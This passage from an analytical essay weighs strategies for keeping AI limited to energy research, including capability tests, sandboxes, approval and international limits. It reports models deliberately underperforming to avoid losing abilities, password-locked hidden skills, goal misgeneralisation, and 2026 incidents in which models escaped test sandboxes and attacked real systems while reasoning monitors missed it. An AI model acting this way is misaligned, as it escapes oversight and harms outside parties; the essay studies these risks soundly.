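OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in November 2026. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would agree on limits based on measurements including pretraining loss, which shows how badly a language model predicts text in its first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

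Unlike a compute cap, a limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods. It might also have given warning of a recent acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one measure among several.

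Kaplan objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports his figures. OpenAI's o1 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5 on a capability index, to GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, to o3's 149. Developers can also change the loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. If they couldn't lower the loss further, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

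A regulator could instead limit what the finished model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous and then test for them. In one kind of test, novices work through a harmless simulation of an attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates. For an AI that designs batteries, the most important tests would cover subjects other than batteries.

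If a model fails every test for dangerous capabilities, its developer can argue that it is incapable of causing a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument, and lists it alongside arguments that people can control the AI, trust it, or defer to an AI adviser's judgement. A capability ceiling relies on the inability argument, so the tests must be set at a level of difficulty that a dangerous model would pass and a safe one would fail.

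Models soon outgrow the tests. Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability *C* to its score on a test of difficulty *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* describes how sharply scores rise with capability. If *a* is 2, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, 88% when it is one unit higher and 98% when it is two units higher. Any further improvement can add at most two percentage points, so a near-perfect score shows that the model has reached a certain level, but not how far above that level it is.

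This has already happened with some of the hardest tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take people at least 16 hours, and that it was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by setting an upper bound on their risk. If no test is hard enough, companies no longer have good evidence for that bound. The funder Open Philanthropy also concluded that capability tests were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected.

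Regulators could at least watch for sudden jumps in the rate of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. Officials could use such a system to decide when to look more closely, but a government would hesitate to halt an industry on that evidence alone.

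### Hidden abilities

A model that fails a test might still pass with better instructions, better software tools or more time. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for models with basic and carefully improved instructions and tools, because these can greatly change the results. A battery company that buys a model might spend months getting better results from it, far longer than the testers had.

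A model could also do badly on purpose. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported an experiment in which models read that a high arithmetic score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. Several then gave more wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem called goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal close to the intended one but different, so it behaves well throughout training and testing. For example, developers might think they had taught an AI to stop if a chemist objects, when in fact it had learned to stop if a chemist is watching.

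Testers can look for hidden skills by training a copy of the model on the task. In a 2024 experiment, researchers made language models perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. A model trained to be bad at something may therefore still have the ability, and a user who can retrain the model could recover it.

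### When models under test reached real systems

Developers who aren't sure what an AI can do can still restrict what it can reach by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from everything else. Several sandboxes failed in 2026.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. They were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products.

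In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic later replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

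Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model eventually realised that its surroundings were real and stopped at once, but it continued in most replays. Anthropic describes the common faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

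Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. That is encouraging for a battery laboratory, which can run its AI on a computer with no outside connection and bring papers in on a disk. The laboratory should also test for an internet connection from inside the sandbox before each run, because the instructions given to Claude were wrong about internet access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

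Isolation can also fail when it is set up correctly. The test environment that OpenAI's models broke out of in July was isolated, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The network there worked as intended, so a more secure barrier would not have helped. An energy AI that needs live market prices or weather data will be in a similar position, unless its operators let it receive data but not send any.

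Monitors can add further protection. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents and found that those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the internet was simulated.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Suppose a model tries something harmful in one run out of 100, and a monitor misses one harmful run out of 100. If the failures are independent, one run in 10,000 ends in undetected harm. But if the reasoning that misleads the model also misleads the monitor half the time, the figure is one in 200.

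The failure probability that Aguirre asks for is much harder to estimate for an AI's conduct than for a wall or a switch. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, partly because the models' output described the exercise as a simulation, this time correctly. The company's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

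### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each action would have stopped these incidents if the person had understood the requests. Hubinger argues that approval is little burden when an AI is helping with a few important decisions. Choosing which compound to make next is that kind of decision.

Approval works less well when requests are frequent and almost always harmless. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. The reviewer will see a dangerous request about once every 50 days, after approving thousands of others. Many people would have stopped reading carefully by then. The reviewer may also lack the knowledge to recognise the danger, especially if the AI is better at chemistry than anyone on site.

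Laboratories can reduce approval requests by building limits into the equipment. A furnace can have a switch that cuts the power above a certain temperature, and a robot can have access to only 40 approved chemicals. The AI can then work freely within those limits and ask a person only before going beyond them. These limits don't depend on the AI's honesty or the reviewer's attention. However, chemicals that are safe separately can be dangerous when mixed, so somebody has to check the combinations too.

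### Can an AI stay ordinary outside its field?

The limited-AI strategy often assumes an AI that is above expert level in one field and ordinary or useless in others. Narrow models fit this profile, even as they improve. AlphaFold can become much better at predicting protein structures without learning to write a persuasive letter, because it has no way to read or write one.

Narrow AI systems can be less reliable within their field than they look. Keep The Future Human warns that they may have weaknesses in unusual cases. In 2023 an amateur Go player beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games with a simple strategy that a strong human opponent would have noticed. A surrogate model of the power grid might likewise predict the grid's behavior better than any engineer on normal days, but much worse during a rare combination of failures.

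General models are more even in ability across subjects. The single number that Ho and colleagues assign to each model predicts its scores on individual tests fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation between models on tests with more than 25 results. Claude models, however, did better at coding and worse on a test that used images than their overall capability suggested. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but not in software engineering, though a model slightly behind the leader in a subject is still unusually good at it.

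These figures don't prove that skill in one subject produces skill in another, because companies train their models to be good at everything. A company that trained only for chemistry might get a more uneven model. There is still some reason to expect transfer, because an AI that sets up simulations has to write and repair computer programs, and those skills are also useful for breaking into computers. A developer could probably limit a battery-design AI's knowledge of medieval history more easily than its programming skill.

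Training in one narrow area can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. Afterwards it sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, which the original model almost never did. So a company that trains a general model further on battery research has to test it again on other subjects.

A model's profile can also change after its release. Aguirre argues that if people can download and modify a powerful system, they can probably remove its built-in safety measures. They could also train it in a new subject. A company avoids this if it keeps the model on its own computers and only lets customers send it questions, as long as nobody steals the model.

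A general model with modest knowledge of chemistry becomes much better at it when it can consult an above-expert chemistry program, so testing the two separately would underestimate what they can do together. Even so, a laboratory that wants above-expert skill in only some fields would probably do best to keep that skill in narrow programs and use the weakest general model that can coordinate them. It would then have to test the whole combination again whenever it replaced the general model.

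## What can go wrong even if the limits hold?

Even if the battery designer stays in its field, acts only with approval and never becomes more capable than its makers allow, it could still contribute to harm, because people decide how to use its results. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) argues that a deep enough understanding of nature is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics made semiconductors and much of materials science possible, but it also underpinned nuclear weapons. Nielsen finds it hard to see how people could have had those benefits without the weapons.

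He reasons that anyone who learns to control a property can usually push it in either direction. A chemist who knows what makes a compound poisonous can avoid poisons or look for them. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in a 1955 essay, quoted in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". If so, an AI that is excellent at materials science would be dual use even if it did nothing else.

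Nielsen calls this a heuristic and admits that it fits nuclear weapons badly, because a chain reaction is a new phenomenon rather than more of an old one. He also thinks that only experience can show whether deeper understanding does more good than harm. His main worry is superintelligence, which could find new dangers much faster than people can prepare for them. He writes that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence did not seem to be coming. His argument therefore partly supports the limited-AI strategy, but he also identifies a danger that the limits don't remove.

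### Explosives and poisons

Energetic materials, such as explosives and rocket propellants, store a lot of energy and release it quickly. Researchers already design them with AI and publish the work openly, as in *Generative Chemical Language Models for Energetic Materials Discovery* (2026). Mining companies and rocket makers can use the results lawfully, so this research is an observed case of dual use but not of misuse.

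The best-known example of a narrow model producing dangerous designs comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company. Its model proposed new drugs and penalised any molecule it predicted to be toxic. In an experiment published in 2022, the company's scientists changed the model to reward predicted toxicity instead. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The model worked only on chemistry and had no goals of its own, so most of the limits that Suleyman and Aguirre propose would not have prevented this.

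The scientists made none of the molecules, and making them is much harder than listing them. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) suggests that AI may amplify existing risks more than it creates new ones, and that the gap between a model's output and laboratory work helps keep these risks manageable. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) points out that many people with the skill to misuse a chemistry model could also find what they need without it.

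The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that general-purpose AI can already provide detailed information relevant to chemical and biological weapons. The effect on overall risk is much less certain, because a novice still has to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Any resulting increase in attacks is therefore conjecture. The risk would exist without AI, but would probably be somewhat smaller.

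Discovered Materials found that AI has difficulty writing recipes for new compounds. This currently gives some protection against misuse. If laboratories published their failed attempts, AI would learn to write better recipes for everyone, including people with bad intentions. Poor recipes also endanger honest users, because Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 often wrote ones that were badly flawed or dangerous to try.

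*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns particularly about systems that connect the stages of research, from searching papers to troubleshooting procedures and controlling laboratory robots. Such systems supply practical skill as well as facts, and they would also be the most useful kind for a legitimate battery laboratory.

### Fusion neutrons and nuclear fuel

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a fusion plant in normal operation contains neither. But fusion releases neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium if an operator puts the uranium in the right place. Chew and Ngo (2026), in *Is Fusion Energy Proliferation Resistant?*, consider this unlikely because it would require a facility designed for the purpose.

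Hammoud and Khan (2026), in *A new look at non-proliferation for fusion energy*, worry more about gaps in the rules. International inspectors verify declared nuclear material, which doesn't include strong neutron sources or tritium. Export controls do cover tritium, which can increase the power of a nuclear weapon. Commercial plants would hold far more of it than laboratories do now. Hammoud and Khan add that no British regulator is responsible for preventing the misuse of fusion technology. In the United States, the Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework* criticises a proposed federal rule for including almost nothing about safeguards.

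This risk has only been modelled, since nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant. Fusion companies tend to think existing controls are enough. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022), co-written by people from the fusion company Helion, calls the dangers theoretical and recommends export controls instead of the inspections that fission plants receive. According to *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024), specialists also tend to assume that a government wanting a bomb would use fission first. That assumption is reasonable for the first few fusion plants, but *Analyzing the Nuclear Weapons Proliferation Risk Posed by a Mature Fusion Technology* warns that if fusion spread worldwide, there could be too many plants for monitoring and diplomacy to cope with.

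AI adds to this risk mainly by bringing fusion forward. If better plasma control saved five years, regulators would have five fewer years to prepare. They could use the remaining time to develop antineutrino detectors. When neutrons strike uranium, some of its atoms split, and the fragments give off antineutrinos, particles that no practical shield can stop. Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025) calculate in *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors* that a fairly small detector at the plant could confirm secret production within 30 days. Nobody has tested one at a fusion plant because no fusion plant exists yet.

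Fusion research already openly serves military purposes. Pacific Fusion, a start-up that hopes to sell electricity, is building a test site in Albuquerque. The site is also meant to expose weapons parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026). The American government wants such tests so it can check its arsenal without exploding bombs.

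Fusion plants will also need lithium-6, a scarce form of lithium that has uses in thermonuclear weapons. The old American process for separating it, which ended in 1963, polluted the surrounding soil with mercury. Researchers in Texas and Zürich announced a mercury-free method in 2025. *Nuclear Fusion and its National Security Considerations* (Lashanlo, 2026) notes that such advances may force governments to update their export controls. AI is well suited to improving chemical separation, so it could make the process cleaner but also make the material easier to obtain.

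Uranium enrichment plants can supply power stations or bombs, depending on how far they enrich the uranium. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a European company that made fuel for power stations, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme. This happened without AI, and it is conjecture that AI would make enrichment much easier. Better materials can also reduce the danger. Over several decades, engineers converted many research reactors to fuel that isn't enriched enough for a bomb. Glaser (2026), in *Beyond the Horizon*, credits this American-led effort with greatly strengthening the non-proliferation system.

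### Which safeguards survive an open release?

The best reply to Nielsen comes from a sceptic he imagines in *ASI existential risk* (2025), who says that people will control the equipment, screen orders for dangerous ingredients and police those who try to misuse them. Nuclear weapons are good evidence for this. Nielsen notes that amateurs have produced plausible bomb designs, but that the shortage of fissile material still stops people like them from building a bomb. For the same reason, AI is less likely to spread nuclear weapons than chemical or biological ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

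Some of these safeguards depend on who has the model.

| Safeguard | Model kept on its owner's computers | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who the users are | Possible | Impossible after release |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Partly effective | Often easy to remove |
| Recording requests for later investigation | Possible | Impossible if the user runs the model privately |
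| Screening orders for chemicals | Possible | Possible |
| Licensing equipment and inspecting nuclear sites | Possible | Possible |

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a chemistry model. Checks on the model stop 90% of them, and chemical suppliers stop 95% of the rest, so five people succeed. If the developer releases the model openly, the suppliers face all 1,000, and 50 succeed. The suppliers' checks still prevent most of the harm, but ten times as many people succeed. This example assumes that suppliers are equally good at stopping everyone, but people who can get past a developer's checks may also be better at deceiving suppliers, in which case open release would add fewer successes.

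Work on biology suggests that protections built into an openly released model can be undone. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of genomes, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Nielsen thinks users could quickly restore the missing ability with further training, and the developers also warn of this. In a separate study, a group led by Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars to make an open language model much more helpful for dangerous biology. Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on public release, similar to those on details of nuclear weapons.

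Applying that rule to all materials research would do a lot of damage. Chemists share their databases and many of their models, and a model that estimates crystal energies would be little help to a poisoner. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead of whole fields. A developer could openly release a model of battery cathodes but check who uses one that predicts toxicity or explosive power. Such selective control is harder with a general model that covers all of chemistry, which is another reason to keep above-expert skill in narrow programs.

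Nielsen objects to relying on safeguards because institutions adapt slowly, while superintelligence could discover threats very quickly. Limited AI would probably discover them more slowly, so the sceptic's argument for relying on safeguards is stronger here than it is for superintelligence.

### Harm that nobody intends

Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safe in a kitchen. Scientists took decades to find out that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. An AI that searched for a stable refrigerant that wasn't poisonous or flammable would have ranked CFCs highly while staying within its limits.

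Nielsen concludes from cases like this that markets deal well with dangers that hurt the customer quickly and visibly, but much less well with harm that is slow, hard to measure or spread across many people. For example, buyers will soon abandon a battery that catches fire, but they may keep buying a solvent that slowly builds up in groundwater.

Such harm is well documented without AI. Faster discovery could add to it if new chemicals reached the market faster than regulators could examine them. If an agency can study 100 substances a year and industry introduces 300, 200 a year go into use unexamined or wait in a queue. AI could also predict which substances will be toxic or slow to break down, so the overall effect could be better or worse, depending largely on whether anyone pays for those predictions.

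### Who would own the results?

A company with the best models, data and robotic laboratories could hold the patents on many important energy materials. Patents usually last 20 years from filing. If a new battery reaches the market ten years after the company files, the company has ten years of exclusive sales. If AI cuts the wait to five years, the company has 15. Customers would get the battery earlier but might pay monopoly prices for longer.

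This power can come from manufacturing experience and scale as well as from patents. The holders of the main patents on lithium iron phosphate batteries let Chinese manufacturers use them free of charge for batteries sold in China. By the time those patents expired in 2022, the manufacturers had years of practice and very large factories, and they still dominate production. Concentration in energy technology has therefore already occurred without AI. The claim that AI would make it much worse is conjecture, but it is plausible given the high cost of leading models and laboratories.

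In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre worries about power concentrating in a few companies, in governments or in the AI systems themselves. If the limits hold, the AI systems should not gain such power. He doubts that releasing models openly would solve the other two problems, because a few companies still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He prefers public or nonprofit development, or partial public ownership of the large AI companies, with dividends for citizens. For energy research, a government could also require cheap licences for any material that a publicly funded AI discovers.

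This aim conflicts with the safeguards against misuse. Keeping a model on its owner's computers makes misuse harder, but it also lets the owner decide who can do the best research. Monitoring has a similar drawback, since it gives power to whoever does the watching. Nielsen hopes that technical designs can reduce this problem. In one idea for nuclear inspections, an inspector could confirm that an object is what its owner declares without learning how it works. Nielsen doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build a whole monitoring system on such principles.

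### Mining, land and oil revenue

Cheap energy makes it profitable to mine poorer ore. A mine has to process at least 100 tonnes of rock to get a tonne of copper from ore that is 1% copper, and at least 400 tonnes if the ore is 0.25% copper. Falling energy costs could therefore lead to larger pits and more waste per tonne of metal. But they would also make recycling cheaper, and AI might find substitutes for scarce metals. Ore grades have declined at many copper mines, but nobody can yet say which of these effects AI would strengthen most.

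The amount of land needed depends on the energy source. A large solar farm takes up roughly 10 square kilometres for each terawatt-hour it produces in a year. At that rate, producing all the electricity the world now uses, about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, would take an area the size of Italy, or 0.2% of the world's land. If cheap power led people to use ten times as much, the area would be nearly the size of India. Rooftop panels would reduce the land needed, and fusion plants would need far less.

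Countries that export oil and gas could lose much of their income. If a government gets 90% of its revenue from oil, and the price falls by half while the country sells a fifth less, its total revenue falls by 54%. It might then be unable to pay its soldiers and teachers. Oil exporters had severe budget crises after prices collapsed in 2014. Solar power and electric cars will reduce demand for oil with or without AI, so AI would mainly leave these countries less time to find other income.

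Importing countries would gain, and Lashanlo expects domestic fusion to reduce the leverage of foreign energy suppliers. But fusion could also create new dependence, because only China and Russia actively produce lithium-6, according to World Nuclear Association figures she cites.

### Would better energy technology hasten superintelligence?

AI companies want more electricity and better chips, and some energy research could provide both. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in Pacific Fusion, said that if fusion came to supply most of America's electricity, "it solves all the problems" that AI's energy demand creates (nuclear-news, *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth*, 2026). The limited-AI strategy might therefore help remove an obstacle to the superintelligence it was meant to postpone.

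Lower electricity prices alone would make little difference to AI development. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy was only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing leading models, so even free power would let a company buy at most about 6% more of everything else. The supply of power matters more. A company with enough electricity for only half its chips could double its computing with a larger grid connection, and AI could help it get one by speeding up grid studies.

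Better chip materials could have a larger effect. The heat-conducting insulators that Discovered Materials is looking for would let manufacturers stack memory directly on top of processors. The company says this could cut the energy needed to move each bit of data by a factor of 10 to 100. If moving data takes 60% of a chip's energy, a tenfold cut would reduce the chip's total energy use by 54%, so the same power supply could run about 2.2 times as much computing. A hundredfold cut would allow only about 2.5 times as much, because the other 40% of the energy use would stay the same.

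If better training methods bring a sixfold gain each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a one-time gain of 2.2 times equals about five months of that progress. This is a rough calculation, and the necessary material doesn't exist yet. If the material took the usual ten years or more to reach factories, it would arrive too late to affect a superintelligence built around 2030. It could matter a great deal during a longer pause, when it would make computing cheaper for anyone outside the agreement.

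AI already speeds up chip design more directly. Nielsen cites Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, a narrow system that has helped lay out several generations of Google's AI chips. In hours, it produces layouts that match or beat those that take people weeks or months. This part of the feedback has been observed and wouldn't exist without AI, though AI companies would still look for more power and better chips without AI's help.

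Supporters of limited AI could leave chip materials out of their programmes. That would follow Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. But an insulator that cools the electronics in an electric car or a solar inverter might also cool a stacked processor, and once the recipe is public, chip makers can use it.

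## Would companies and governments stop at the limit?

A company that limits its battery-designing AI pays for that caution itself, while most of the extra safety benefits other people. If a rival gives its own system a little more autonomy, it may sell a better product and take the cautious company's customers, and the world will not be much safer for the company's restraint. Suleyman calls this a "collective action problem", because less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than the kind he wants to build.

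### A game with two players

Suppose two companies, A and B, have reached an agreed limit. Each can stop there or go slightly further. The table gives the value of each outcome to the two companies, with A's score first.

| | B stops | B goes further |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes further | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A scores 4 by going further and 3 by stopping. If B goes further, A scores 2 by following and 1 by stopping. So A does better by going further whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go further and score 2, when they would each have scored 3 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Once both companies have gone further, they face the same choice again from the new level, so a series of small steps can take them far past the limit.

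An inspector can change the result if companies face a penalty for being caught past the limit. Going further gains a company 1 point, so it will stop if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 1 point. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2 points.

Fear can change the result too. Suppose that whenever either company goes further, the danger of a catastrophe lowers both companies' scores by 2 points. If B stops, A scores 3 by stopping and 2 by going further. If B goes further, A scores −1 by stopping and 0 by going further too. Each company will therefore stop if it is confident that the other will, so being able to check on each other matters more than punishment.

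People in the industry mostly describe the first game. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused some training after his company's models broke into outside systems. He said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. Under one proposal, summarised by Fudan University, laboratories in several countries would pause only if the others did too and everyone could verify it.

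Owners of narrow energy tools face little pressure to broaden them. Being able to write contracts, for example, wouldn't make a power-flow model any better at modeling power flows. The pressure is greater for owners of the general models that coordinate research, because customers will pay for each added ability.

### What the companies have done

Microsoft's best-known system for a single field is still MAI-DxO, which runs on other companies' general models and improves when those models improve. Microsoft therefore benefits when OpenAI or Google builds more capable general models, whatever limits Microsoft puts on its own.

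In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for those models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These rules make Suleyman's promise of "real restrictions on autonomy" more specific. But a model could obey them all while outperforming experts in every field, so they don't impose his limit on subject area. Microsoft has not used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody can yet compare its conduct with the code.

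Anthropic has taken steps that outsiders can measure, although it isn't pursuing the limited-AI strategy. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he wants to slow it down. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that advance its models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones.

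Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the six weeks is not lost, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait.

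The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model. Amodei also wants a law requiring all the leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects of both waits, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is fully automated (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
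| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the waits achieve so little because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

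Amodei expects Anthropic's example to spread through a "Race to the Top". When recruits join because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game above, this adds a reward for stopping. The reward could plausibly be large enough to spread practices that are easy to adopt, such as giving outside evaluators access to the company, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up a whole generation of models. Amodei also admits that the leading company has the most influence, and that by staying ahead it speeds up everyone else.

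The US government has so far preferred promises from companies. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), but a moral obligation adds no penalty for companies that break it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each company's ad hoc decisions.

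### Plan A's agreement

Plan A would rely on inspections instead of promises. *Introducing Plan A* explains that only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The American and Chinese governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to make sure they complied.

The governments would then look for the chips that customers already have. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station can produce, so they are hard to hide. Sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. Plan A estimates that the search would find 98.5% of all chips. The two countries would move these to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could watch what the other was training. The monitoring equipment would take another one or two years to develop. Once it was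 in place, the governments would raise the capability ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.

Each country would also put its data centres within the other's reach, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular messages of approval from the other country, which could destroy the data centres if it detected cheating.

Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares many of America's worries and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Current diplomacy is a long way from such a deal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

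Many critics doubt that there could ever be a limit. Mowshowitz lists ten objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and the first two are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He also expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to bargain hard, since the chip industry depends on them.

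Even willing governments would disagree about what the ceiling forbids. A critic of the AI Futures Project gives an example from the project's own scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job from small amounts of data. The critic points out that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute over whether this is allowed, short of destroying data centres. Learning from small amounts of data is also one of the improvements that energy researchers most want, because experiments in a battery laboratory, for example, are slow and expensive.

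### Why the ceiling would not last

Plan A says the ceiling could hold for decades at most. Alexander's best precedent is the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. They lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the last treaty expired in 2026. He says the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

The hidden chips become more dangerous as training methods improve. If methods improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need less than two and a half years to match what all the world's chips could have trained at the start. Plan A therefore holds back new methods and raises capability mostly by adding chips, because a secret project can copy a published method but not a data centre. For this reason, Plan A estimates that a hidden project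 would need more than a decade. Holding back methods would not help once ordinary university computers were powerful enough for the training, because inspectors could not find them all.

Adding chips would also make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about 15 days in 2033 (365/5²) and 14 hours in 2040 (365/5⁴ days).

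The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. The fear of retaliation that discourages both sides from attacking in a nuclear standoff would here discourage them from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. It would also have to destroy robots and chip factories, or the United States could soon rebuild. By then, much of the physical economy might depend on those robots and factories, including any new energy industry they had built.

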